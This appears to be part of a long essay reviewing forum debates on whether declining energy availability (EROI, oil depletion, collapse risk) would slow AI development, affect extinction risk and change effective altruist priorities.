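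The example leaves out the power grid, storage, and the conversion of vehicles and smelters to electricity. Underwood knew that storage and conversion would add to the cost but doubted that they would change its scale. Biteau thought they might, and added that the best sites would run out and that China, which makes over 80% of solar panels, could raise its prices. The example also overstates the cost in one way, because it replaces each unit of fossil energy with a unit of electricity, although electric machines waste much less energy.

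A commenter called vincentzh defended Biteau's original claim. Underwood had treated the price of a panel as independent of the energy needed to make it. Biophysical economists hold that the two are closely tied. Let *E* be total energy produced, and suppose that equipment costs *k* dollars for each unit of energy used to make it. The energy needed to make all the equipment is *E*/EROI, so:

cost of the energy system = *k* × *E* / EROI

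If the whole economy produces *m* dollars of GDP for each unit of energy, then GDP = *m* × *E*. Dividing one by the other gives:

energy system's share of GDP = (*k*/*m*) / EROI

When *k* equals *m*, an EROI of 2 does mean half of GDP. But Underwood's example fits the same formula. A watt of his panels yields about 40 kilowatt-hours over its life, so at an EROI of 2, making that watt takes 20 kilowatt-hours. At $1 per watt, *k* is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Dividing world GDP of $87 trillion by 300 million gigawatt-hours gives an *m* of 29 cents. The ratio *k*/*m* is 0.17, and half of that is the same 9%.

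The disagreement is therefore about the ratio of *k* to *m*. Heavy industry generally uses more energy per dollar of output than services do, so *k* is probably well below *m*, which favours Underwood. But he kept the price at $1 while lowering the EROI to 2, and a panel that took that much energy to make would probably cost more. Historical evidence partly supports each side. Fizaine and Court (2016), in *The energy-economic growth relationship*, found that between 1800 and 2011 fossil energy became cheaper as its EROI rose, but that the relationship changed over time, a shift they linked to innovation.

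Biteau dropped the claim about half of society's resources from his long document. He still thought that a complex society needs a high EROI, because most past societies, including hunter-gatherers, had an EROI above 10. He also cited an estimate that transport alone requires an EROI of 3, counting roads and trucks.

Robin replied that such minimums depend on where one draws the boundary. Counting a solar-powered panel factory as one system, instead of counting each panel, can raise the EROI from 10 to 100 even though nothing physical has changed. Court and Fizaine, the economists behind the 11:1 figure, also urge care in *EROI minimum et croissance économique* (2023), explaining why these seemingly simple ideas are difficult to use in practice.

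To support his point, Underwood imagined a robot that builds solar panels in space and beams the surplus energy to Earth. He said its EROI would hardly matter to people on Earth because it would use none of their resources. Biteau answered that a robot with an EROI of 1.01 would need 10,000 times as many panels as one with an EROI of 100. The correct factor is about 100, as the last column of the table shows (101 divided by 1.01). A hundredfold increase would still be ruinous for any system built on Earth, but real solar panels have EROIs far above 1.01.

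### A slow squeeze or a sudden shock

Denkenberger agreed that energy would probably become more expensive and calculated the effect on growth. If energy's share of GDP doubles from 8% to 16% over 30 years, the share left for everything else falls from 92% to 84%, a loss of about 9%. That would lower annual growth from 2% by about 0.3 percentage points, so the economy outside the energy sector would end up about 65% larger instead of 81% larger.

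He thought the price of energy would have to rise at least tenfold to cancel growth altogether for 30 years. This is consistent with the arithmetic, which gives an increase of about elevenfold if the quantity of energy stays the same.

The calculation assumes that people who pay more can get the energy they want, and that 2% growth would otherwise continue. Biteau rejected the first assumption. He also argued that energy costs multiply as they pass through the economy, because the price of oil feeds into the prices of petrol, haulage and everything that lorries carry. Denkenberger doubted that this multiplier exists once an economy has adjusted, though he wished an economist would join the discussion. Denkenberger is right about the accounting, since GDP counts only the value added at each stage. Biteau's point is stronger when a missing input stops a whole factory.

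Biteau's best evidence came from oil shocks. A spike in the oil price preceded or accompanied 10 of the 12 American recessions since the Second World War. Oil rose from $20 in 2002 to $140 in 2008 merely because supply wasn't growing fast enough. He asked what the German government would say if told that losing Russian gas, about 10% of the country's energy, would cost only 0.5 to 0.8% of GDP.

Denkenberger answered that these were sudden events. If energy's share of GDP went from 8% to 10% in one year, that alone would wipe out 2% growth. Depletion is slower, so people would have time to replace boilers, vehicles and suppliers. If oil supply fell short of expected demand by a further 2% each year, the loss would be about 0.8% of all energy a year. Underwood added that a price rise causes a recession once, and that productivity can then grow from the new, lower level even if energy stays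 expensive. He compared energy to American health care, which by his rough figures grew from 7 or 8% of the economy in the 1980s to about 20% while the rest of the economy grew too.

The distinction between sudden and gradual scarcity weakens the case for a permanent recession, but repeated recessions are still a danger. Biteau expected depletion to cause a series of shocks, because a tight market has little spare supply when a war or an export ban interrupts deliveries.

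### Two models of decline

Biteau knew of only one attempt to quantify all this: MEDEAS, an IAM developed largely at the University of Valladolid in Spain. It includes declining EROI, the materials and energy needed for a transition, and damage from climate change. In its main scenario, energy use and GDP per person level off and then fall. They also fall if the modellers remove only the energy limits or only the climate damage. Growth continues only when the modellers remove both, so a decline in MEDEAS is not evidence about energy alone.

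Robin, who had not come across the model before, thought it ignored supply and demand. He said it takes demand as fixed and then projects a shortfall, whereas real buyers would respond to the shortage. It also assumes that recycling rates cannot rise. He concluded that the model might show that energy limits hold GDP down, but not by how much. Denkenberger found it too pessimistic about efficiency, renewables, land and climate damage. Biteau agreed that Robin's points were important limits but asked whether the mainstream models were any better. Robin replied that it is easy to list what a model omits but hard to show which omissions would change its results.

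The older model behind this tradition is World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used for the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. In its standard run, industry needs more and more capital to obtain resources as they deplete. Eventually too little capital remains to replace worn-out factories, and output falls. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues recalibrated World3 to match historical data. The new run still ends in overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

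A good fit to past data gives that forecast only limited support, because the data come from the period of growth and the forecast is about what happens afterward. World3 also treats all non-renewable resources as one stock, so it cannot represent in detail a switch from oil to sunlight and silicon.

### From recession to collapse

Biteau thought collapse was much less likely than recession, and his account of it starts with investment. He cited an estimate that the energy transition could cost as much as $173 trillion over three decades, which he described as twice world GDP. That compares 30 years of spending with one year of output; the annual cost would be about $5.8 trillion, or 6.6% of world GDP in 2019. This is still a large sum, though some of it would replace money that the world now spends on fossil fuels. Robin also objected to treating it as a pure cost. He called solar panels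 "an energy loan, not an energy expenditure," because they produce more energy than it takes to make them.

The next step in the argument is debt, because lenders count on growth. Hagens (2020) argues that rich countries already use finance to extract resources they could not otherwise afford. Biteau feared that once investors saw that growth had ended, they would all try to withdraw their money at once. He wrote that debt was doubling every seven or eight years and the economy only every 20 to 25. At those rates, debt would have roughly tripled relative to GDP between 2000 and 2018. Robin cited International Monetary Fund figures in which the ratio grew by about 1% a year, or a fifth in total. He added that banks had faced stricter capital rules since 2008. Biteau welcomed the rules but still thought a bank run was possible.

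For the steps after that, Biteau relied on a leaked study of peak oil by the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. The Bundeswehr set out to imagine a worst case and described two phases. In the first, the economy shrinks in proportion to the oil supply. Transport and food become more expensive, and governments must choose between feeding people and investing in substitutes. In the second, the economy reaches a tipping point when companies and savers realise that the contraction has no foreseeable end and stop investing. Banks and stock markets fail, currencies lose their value, and trade breaks down. Unemployment, state bankruptcies and famine follow.

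The tipping point depends on expectations. West German unemployment rose fourfold during the 1970s oil crisis, but people knew the crisis would end. If energy costs only slow growth, as in Denkenberger's calculation, savers still have a reason to invest and the second phase does not begin. The Bundeswehr study therefore describes what might follow a long contraction but adds no evidence that one will occur.

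A breakdown of trade would do the most harm to the food supply. By Biteau's figures, fertiliser made with natural gas feeds about 4 billion people, and French cities get only 2% of their food locally. He wrote that the cities would go hungry within weeks if diesel ran out. Robin answered that European countries held more than 61 days of fuel and that factories would close long before food deliveries stopped. He asked for a historical case in which a shortage of materials had caused more than a temporary slowdown and protests. Biteau mentioned Syria and Venezuela, but both had depended on selling oil, and Robin wanted an example of a society that collapsed because it could not buy something.

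Cuba and North Korea are closer precedents for a fall in energy supply. Both relied on cheap Soviet oil and lost much of it when the Soviet Union broke up. North Korea's energy imports fell by 75%. Flooded coal mines needed electricity for their pumps, and the power stations needed coal, so each shortage worsened the other. Farms lost irrigation, fertiliser and pesticides. The government did not adapt, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the famine that followed.

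When Cuba lost about half its oil, people went hungry, but the country avoided mass starvation. The state rationed food, farmers formed cooperatives and used fewer chemicals, and people shared cars. Health care and schools kept running. Biteau admired the recovery but noted that Cuba has a more favorable climate and still imports 60 to 80% of its food.

The comparison suggests that government and social organisation affect how many people die in an energy shortage. It cannot isolate their effect, because North Korea appears to have suffered the larger loss and has harsher winters. Both countries also lost a trading partner and subsidies when they lost their fuel, and neither had decades to prepare. A worldwide decline would probably be slower, but fewer countries would have food or fuel to spare for those in trouble.

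## Would an energy decline hold back AI, and what should effective altruists do?

Biteau made his case about AI in two paragraphs of the second long post. He granted that AI accounted for a very small fraction of energy use, so he did not expect it to run short of electricity. But he thought an energy decline would threaten the social and financial stability and the long supply chains that AI development depended on.

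He described several ways this could happen. Financial crises would leave less money to invest in AI. Companies and governments facing energy and food shortages, unpaid debts and social unrest would lose interest in AI, and companies would cut projects with no immediate return. Scarcer resources would make components more expensive. Chip supply would become less reliable, since a one-minute blackout can interrupt a production process that takes weeks. Biteau thought the likely slowdown in the exponential growth of computing mattered more than the loss of investment.

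Biteau's argument depends on when AGI arrives. In 2022, he wrote that a decline in energy supply would change little if AGI was likely to appear within 10 years, or by about 2032. If AGI took longer and energy supply began to fall first, he thought AGI would become less likely.

Forecasts for AGI have since moved closer. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2020 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the first general AI system in 2062. By April 2026 the median was 2032, the end of Biteau's ten-year window. Half the forecast probability still falls after that date, and people define AGI differently. But energy supply was still growing in 2025, so an energy decline now has less time to start before AGI arrives than it seemed to have in 2022.

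### Robin's two replies

In the comments on *The great energy descent (short version)*, Robin accepted that a stagnant energy supply would put some limit on how fast AI could develop, but he did not think the limit was strong, because the energy needed for a given amount of computing had halved every few years. Biteau answered that energy use was not his concern and that a breakdown in investment was more likely to stop AI.

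Efficiency has continued to improve. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes a study of language models that run on local machines. Their accuracy per watt on chat and reasoning questions rose 5.3-fold in two years, doubling about every ten months. Part of the gain came from better models rather than better chips.

In his other reply, Robin suggested that AI could instead make energy demand grow so fast that the world would add renewables without cutting fossil fuel use, until it ran into the shortage Biteau predicted. AI would then help cause the energy descent. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Doubling every six months means a 16-fold increase in two years, which would roughly triple energy use even after a 5.3-fold gain in efficiency. This comparison is rough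 because the computing figure is for training the largest models, while the efficiency figure is for using small ones.

Biteau also doubted that a society limited to common minerals could keep making computers, noting that a smartphone contains about 60 different metals. Denkenberger thought phones might be difficult but basic computing would not be, because silicon is abundant and chips need only tiny amounts of the elements added to it. But advanced AI needs far more than basic computing, so his answer doesn't address how fast the best chips could improve.

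### Investment and electricity in 2026

Spending on AI did not fall during the oil shortage caused by the Iran war. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies' capital spending would rise by 77% that year, from about $410 billion in 2025. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI, but an increase this large during a severe oil disruption is evidence against the idea that shortages quickly draw money away from AI.

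The war did not test Biteau's argument about a longer crisis, because investors could expect the oil to return, and much of it did within months. A banking crisis that made it hard to borrow could still slow AI, even though the oil shortage did not.

Biteau expected a recession to reduce AI investment, but a fall in AI investment could also cause a recession. In *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, Krugman estimated that the US economy grew at an annual rate of only 1.2% in the first half of 2025 and that AI-related investment was probably all that kept it from stalling. He compared the boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, which ended in a collapse of investment, a recession and a long period of high unemployment.

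Other writers have argued that AI itself could run short of energy. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, called energy "the lifeblood of AI development", partly because data centres run on it. One reply rejected the inference from *The Limits to Growth* that economic decline or collapse was highly probable.

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy that consumers use, so data centres used about 0.3% of that energy. Biteau's description of AI's share was therefore still accurate. The IEA puts the growth in data-centre demand at about 15% a year. At that rate, data centres would use 2.3 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, or roughly 3% of the world's electricity. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres is growing faster than in the rest of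 the sector, and rose by 50% in 2025.

The pressure is greater in some places. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. Biteau did not include this limit in his case about AI. Power lines and transformers take years to build, so a data centre may have to wait for a connection even while the world's energy supply is growing. A country could solve this problem by building a better grid, but that would not help if the world had less energy overall.

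### Could a decline make extinction less likely?

Biteau thought slower progress in AI might be good news, since some people in the field were pessimistic about where it was heading. In the third part of *The great energy descent*, he cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 1 in 6 chance of extinction if current trends continue, and noted that other estimates ranged from 1% to 50%. Most of the danger comes from human technology, including AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, so he thought abundant energy would make the world's situation worse.

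If an energy decline removed the whole 1 in 6 risk, the chance of survival would rise from about 83% to 100%. In expected value, this would be an improvement only if the poorer future were worth at least 83% as much as the richer one. The threshold would be 50% if the risk were 50%, and 99% if it were 1%. Longtermists who hope for a civilisation spread across the galaxy would lose far more value than these thresholds allow if humanity stayed on Earth.

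Biteau anticipated this objection and answered that such a future was not realistic, but he still estimated a 1% chance that humanity would settle other solar systems. If that future were worth a thousand times as much as one confined to Earth, a 1% chance of it would be worth ten times as much as the future on Earth. Biteau's low estimate is therefore not enough to reject this reasoning, though readers can reject it if they distrust calculations based on small chances of enormous gains.

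An energy decline would not reduce every risk. Biteau's argument is strongest for climate change, because burning less fossil fuel means fewer emissions. He pointed out that the most pessimistic climate scenario assumes a sixfold increase in coal use. He also cited studies based on realistic reserves that predict warming of 2 to 3°C, though one of them still gave a 15% probability of 5°C by 2100. Making a dangerous pathogen takes a laboratory but little energy, and several countries already have nuclear weapons. In the second post, Biteau warned of wars over resources and of authoritarian governments that would blame scapegoats, either of which could make nuclear war more likely.

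The effect of an energy decline on AI risk is uncertain too. Slower development would give safety researchers more time, but if companies cut work that brings no immediate return, as Biteau expected, they might cut safety research. O'Neill and colleagues agree with him that an economy devoted to endless growth makes AI more dangerous. They propose that societies choose to cap resource use, treat AI as a commons, and favor tools over systems that act on their own. An unplanned decline would not bring about these reforms, and competition over scarce resources could make them harder to agree on.

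Any reduction in extinction risk has to outweigh the added risk of collapse. Biteau gave a 20% probability to the collapse of all societies this century and doubted that an industrial civilisation could rise again without accessible fossil fuels. In a discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one commenter thought it reasonable to suppose that a collapse could be nearly half as bad for the long-term future as extinction, because later civilisations would find it harder to succeed. On that assumption, a 20% chance of collapse is about as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. An energy decline would then have to eliminate more than half of Ord's 1 in 6 risk to offset the risk of collapse, even without counting deaths from the collapse itself.

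In other forum comments, Biteau argued that machines had made slavery easier to abolish, and that mechanisation and better medicine had helped feminism by freeing women from much household work. He did not think further moral progress was inevitable, because continued access to energy is not guaranteed. A society with less energy might therefore lose some of its moral gains along with its dangerous technologies. But he thought industrial society's moral record was mixed, because it had also created factory farming.

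### The case against settling space

Biteau thought people were unlikely to settle even the solar system, because spaceflight takes a lot of energy and relies on long chains of specialised suppliers. Travel to other stars would require a new kind of propulsion, perhaps using fusion or antimatter. Biteau doubted that growth would last even a few decades, let alone the few centuries that enthusiasts often say would solve such problems.

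Biteau did not expect scarcity to drive people into space either, because a society short of resources would be reluctant to spend them on a decades-long journey with an uncertain reward. He also did not think space mining would help, because asteroids and other planets lack the geological processes that concentrate metals into rich ores on Earth. He suggested that other civilisations might have used up their concentrated energy sources in a few centuries. That could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of life elsewhere in a galaxy with so many stars.

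Denkenberger saw no energy limit that would stop the world from becoming as rich as today's developed countries and expanding into space over the coming centuries. His view depends on solar energy remaining plentiful and cheap to collect. If he is right, a difficult transition away from fossil fuels might delay space settlement but not prevent it. The Fermi paradox does little to settle the disagreement, since the lack of signs of alien civilizations would be equally unsurprising if life were rare.

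### What would change for effective altruists?

Biteau went through the movement's main causes and asked how each would fare with less energy.

| Cause | Biteau's revaluation |
|---|---|
| Climate change | Still serious, but the worst warming is less likely |
| Preparing for catastrophes | More valuable, especially work on feeding people if industry fails |
| Asteroid defence, lab-grown meat and wild animal suffering | Less promising, because they assume plentiful energy in the long run |
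| Global poverty | Programmes should avoid making countries more dependent on fossil fuels, and growth may bring less lasting benefit |
| Farmed animals | As valuable as before, and eating less meat would save energy and crops |

He also warned that a poorer society might support fewer researchers, developers and other service workers, including those in the EA movement. He advised its members to do as much good as they could while they still had the means.

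Biteau's advice on poverty carries the greatest risk if his forecast is wrong. He thought some poor populations might cope better than rich ones because they had kept the skills to live with little energy, and that urbanisation and industrialisation could erode those skills. But growth pays for clinics, schools and food, and people would lose these now to guard against a decline that might never come. A commenter on the third post made a better suggestion, and Biteau agreed with it. They suggested building renewables first in countries that use little energy, where they could replace a larger share of fossil fuels.

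### Proposals and reasons for neglect

Biteau advised effective altruists to put only limited effort into finding new energy sources. Many companies and governments were already working on them, and he thought most of these sources would delay the decline by only a few decades while adding to pollution and prolonging factory farming. He preferred helping people live with less energy, though he said he did not know which actions would be cost-effective.

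He was most hopeful about food. ALLFED studies crises such as a 10% loss of industry or of world harvests, and it has looked at emergency foods including seaweed, leaf protein and crops now fed to animals. Denkenberger has studied how farms could use solar electricity to make nitrogen fertiliser. ALLFED has also proposed a network of shortwave radios to spread instructions in an emergency. This work would also be useful after a war or a volcanic eruption, so its value doesn't depend on Biteau's forecast.

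Biteau also wanted regions to grow more of their own food, store clean water and chlorine, and train more people to farm without synthetic chemicals. He credited Cuba's recovery in the 1990s partly to organic farmers who could teach other farmers. Local production protects people when trade breaks down, but a region that relies only on its own fields is more exposed to a bad harvest, so Biteau's case is stronger for local reserves and skills than for complete self-sufficiency.

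He recommended technology that people could make and repair without long supply chains, and instructions stored on something more durable than hard drives. He wanted communities to build trust before a crisis, experiment with local currencies and more local forms of democracy, and offer psychological support to people who had counted on lasting growth. He also proposed a forecasting tournament on important energy indicators and on the probability of an energy descent, once someone had defined it precisely. A tournament would cost little and would show whether people who follow these indicators share his confidence.

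Biteau gave several reasons why so few people worked on the problem. Politicians and companies rarely look more than five years ahead. A country or company that chooses to use less energy may lose out to competitors, and voters dislike fuel taxes. Researchers specialise, so energy modellers overlook finance and economists overlook energy. People also avoid bad news that comes without an attractive solution. When Hagens discussed the issue with Wall Street traders, they accepted his logic but thought the limits would arrive after their lifetimes.

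These reasons help explain how people could ignore a real danger, but they are not evidence of one. People who believe a mistaken forecast can explain its neglect in the same way. The traders' disagreement about timing also matters more than Biteau allowed, because an energy decline that begins a century from now would leave far more time to replace fossil fuels.

In November 2022, Biteau told Robin that supply chains were at enough risk to justify "building some lifeboats, just in case". Robin asked what the lifeboats were, and agreed that more people should store food. But he doubted that stockpiling copper or lithium made sense, since markets already expected demand for them to rise. He was also unsure that poor countries should prioritize stockpiles over their existing problems.

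Biteau explained that he mainly meant a food system less dependent on oil, gas, phosphorus and working banks. He said Europe's 60 days of diesel were a start, but nobody could rebuild farming in that time. Robin thought the right preparations would depend on how long the crisis lasted and how many people needed food. He suggested better recycling as a neglected cause, because recovering nutrients and metals would save energy and reduce mining whether or not Biteau was right.

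### Biteau's later comments

In January 2023, Biteau shared a draft reply to common objections, covering substitution, coal, transition scenarios and society's ability to adapt. Robin accepted much of the material on oil and efficiency but found the section on renewables unconvincing. He was surprised that the draft ended by suggesting that depletion might reduce extinction risk, and joked that Biteau might be the more optimistic of the two.

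Biteau then had less time for the subject because he had begun looking for effective French charities for EA France. He later co-founded the National Observatory on Insect Farming and published peer-reviewed papers on the industry. His later writing on energy and collapse consists of comments. In July 2023 he became more hopeful about renewables, but he still compared the world economy to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from new ones. He thought the economy needed ever more capital, energy and resources to keep investors' trust, and asked how such a scheme could end smoothly.

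In a January 2025 comment on *The great energy descent (short version)*, D Neil Jones wrote that surplus energy had sped up cultural and biological evolution beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Biteau agreed that people had little control over the process, and added that pursuing ever more energy would make it easier and easier for humanity to destroy itself by accident.
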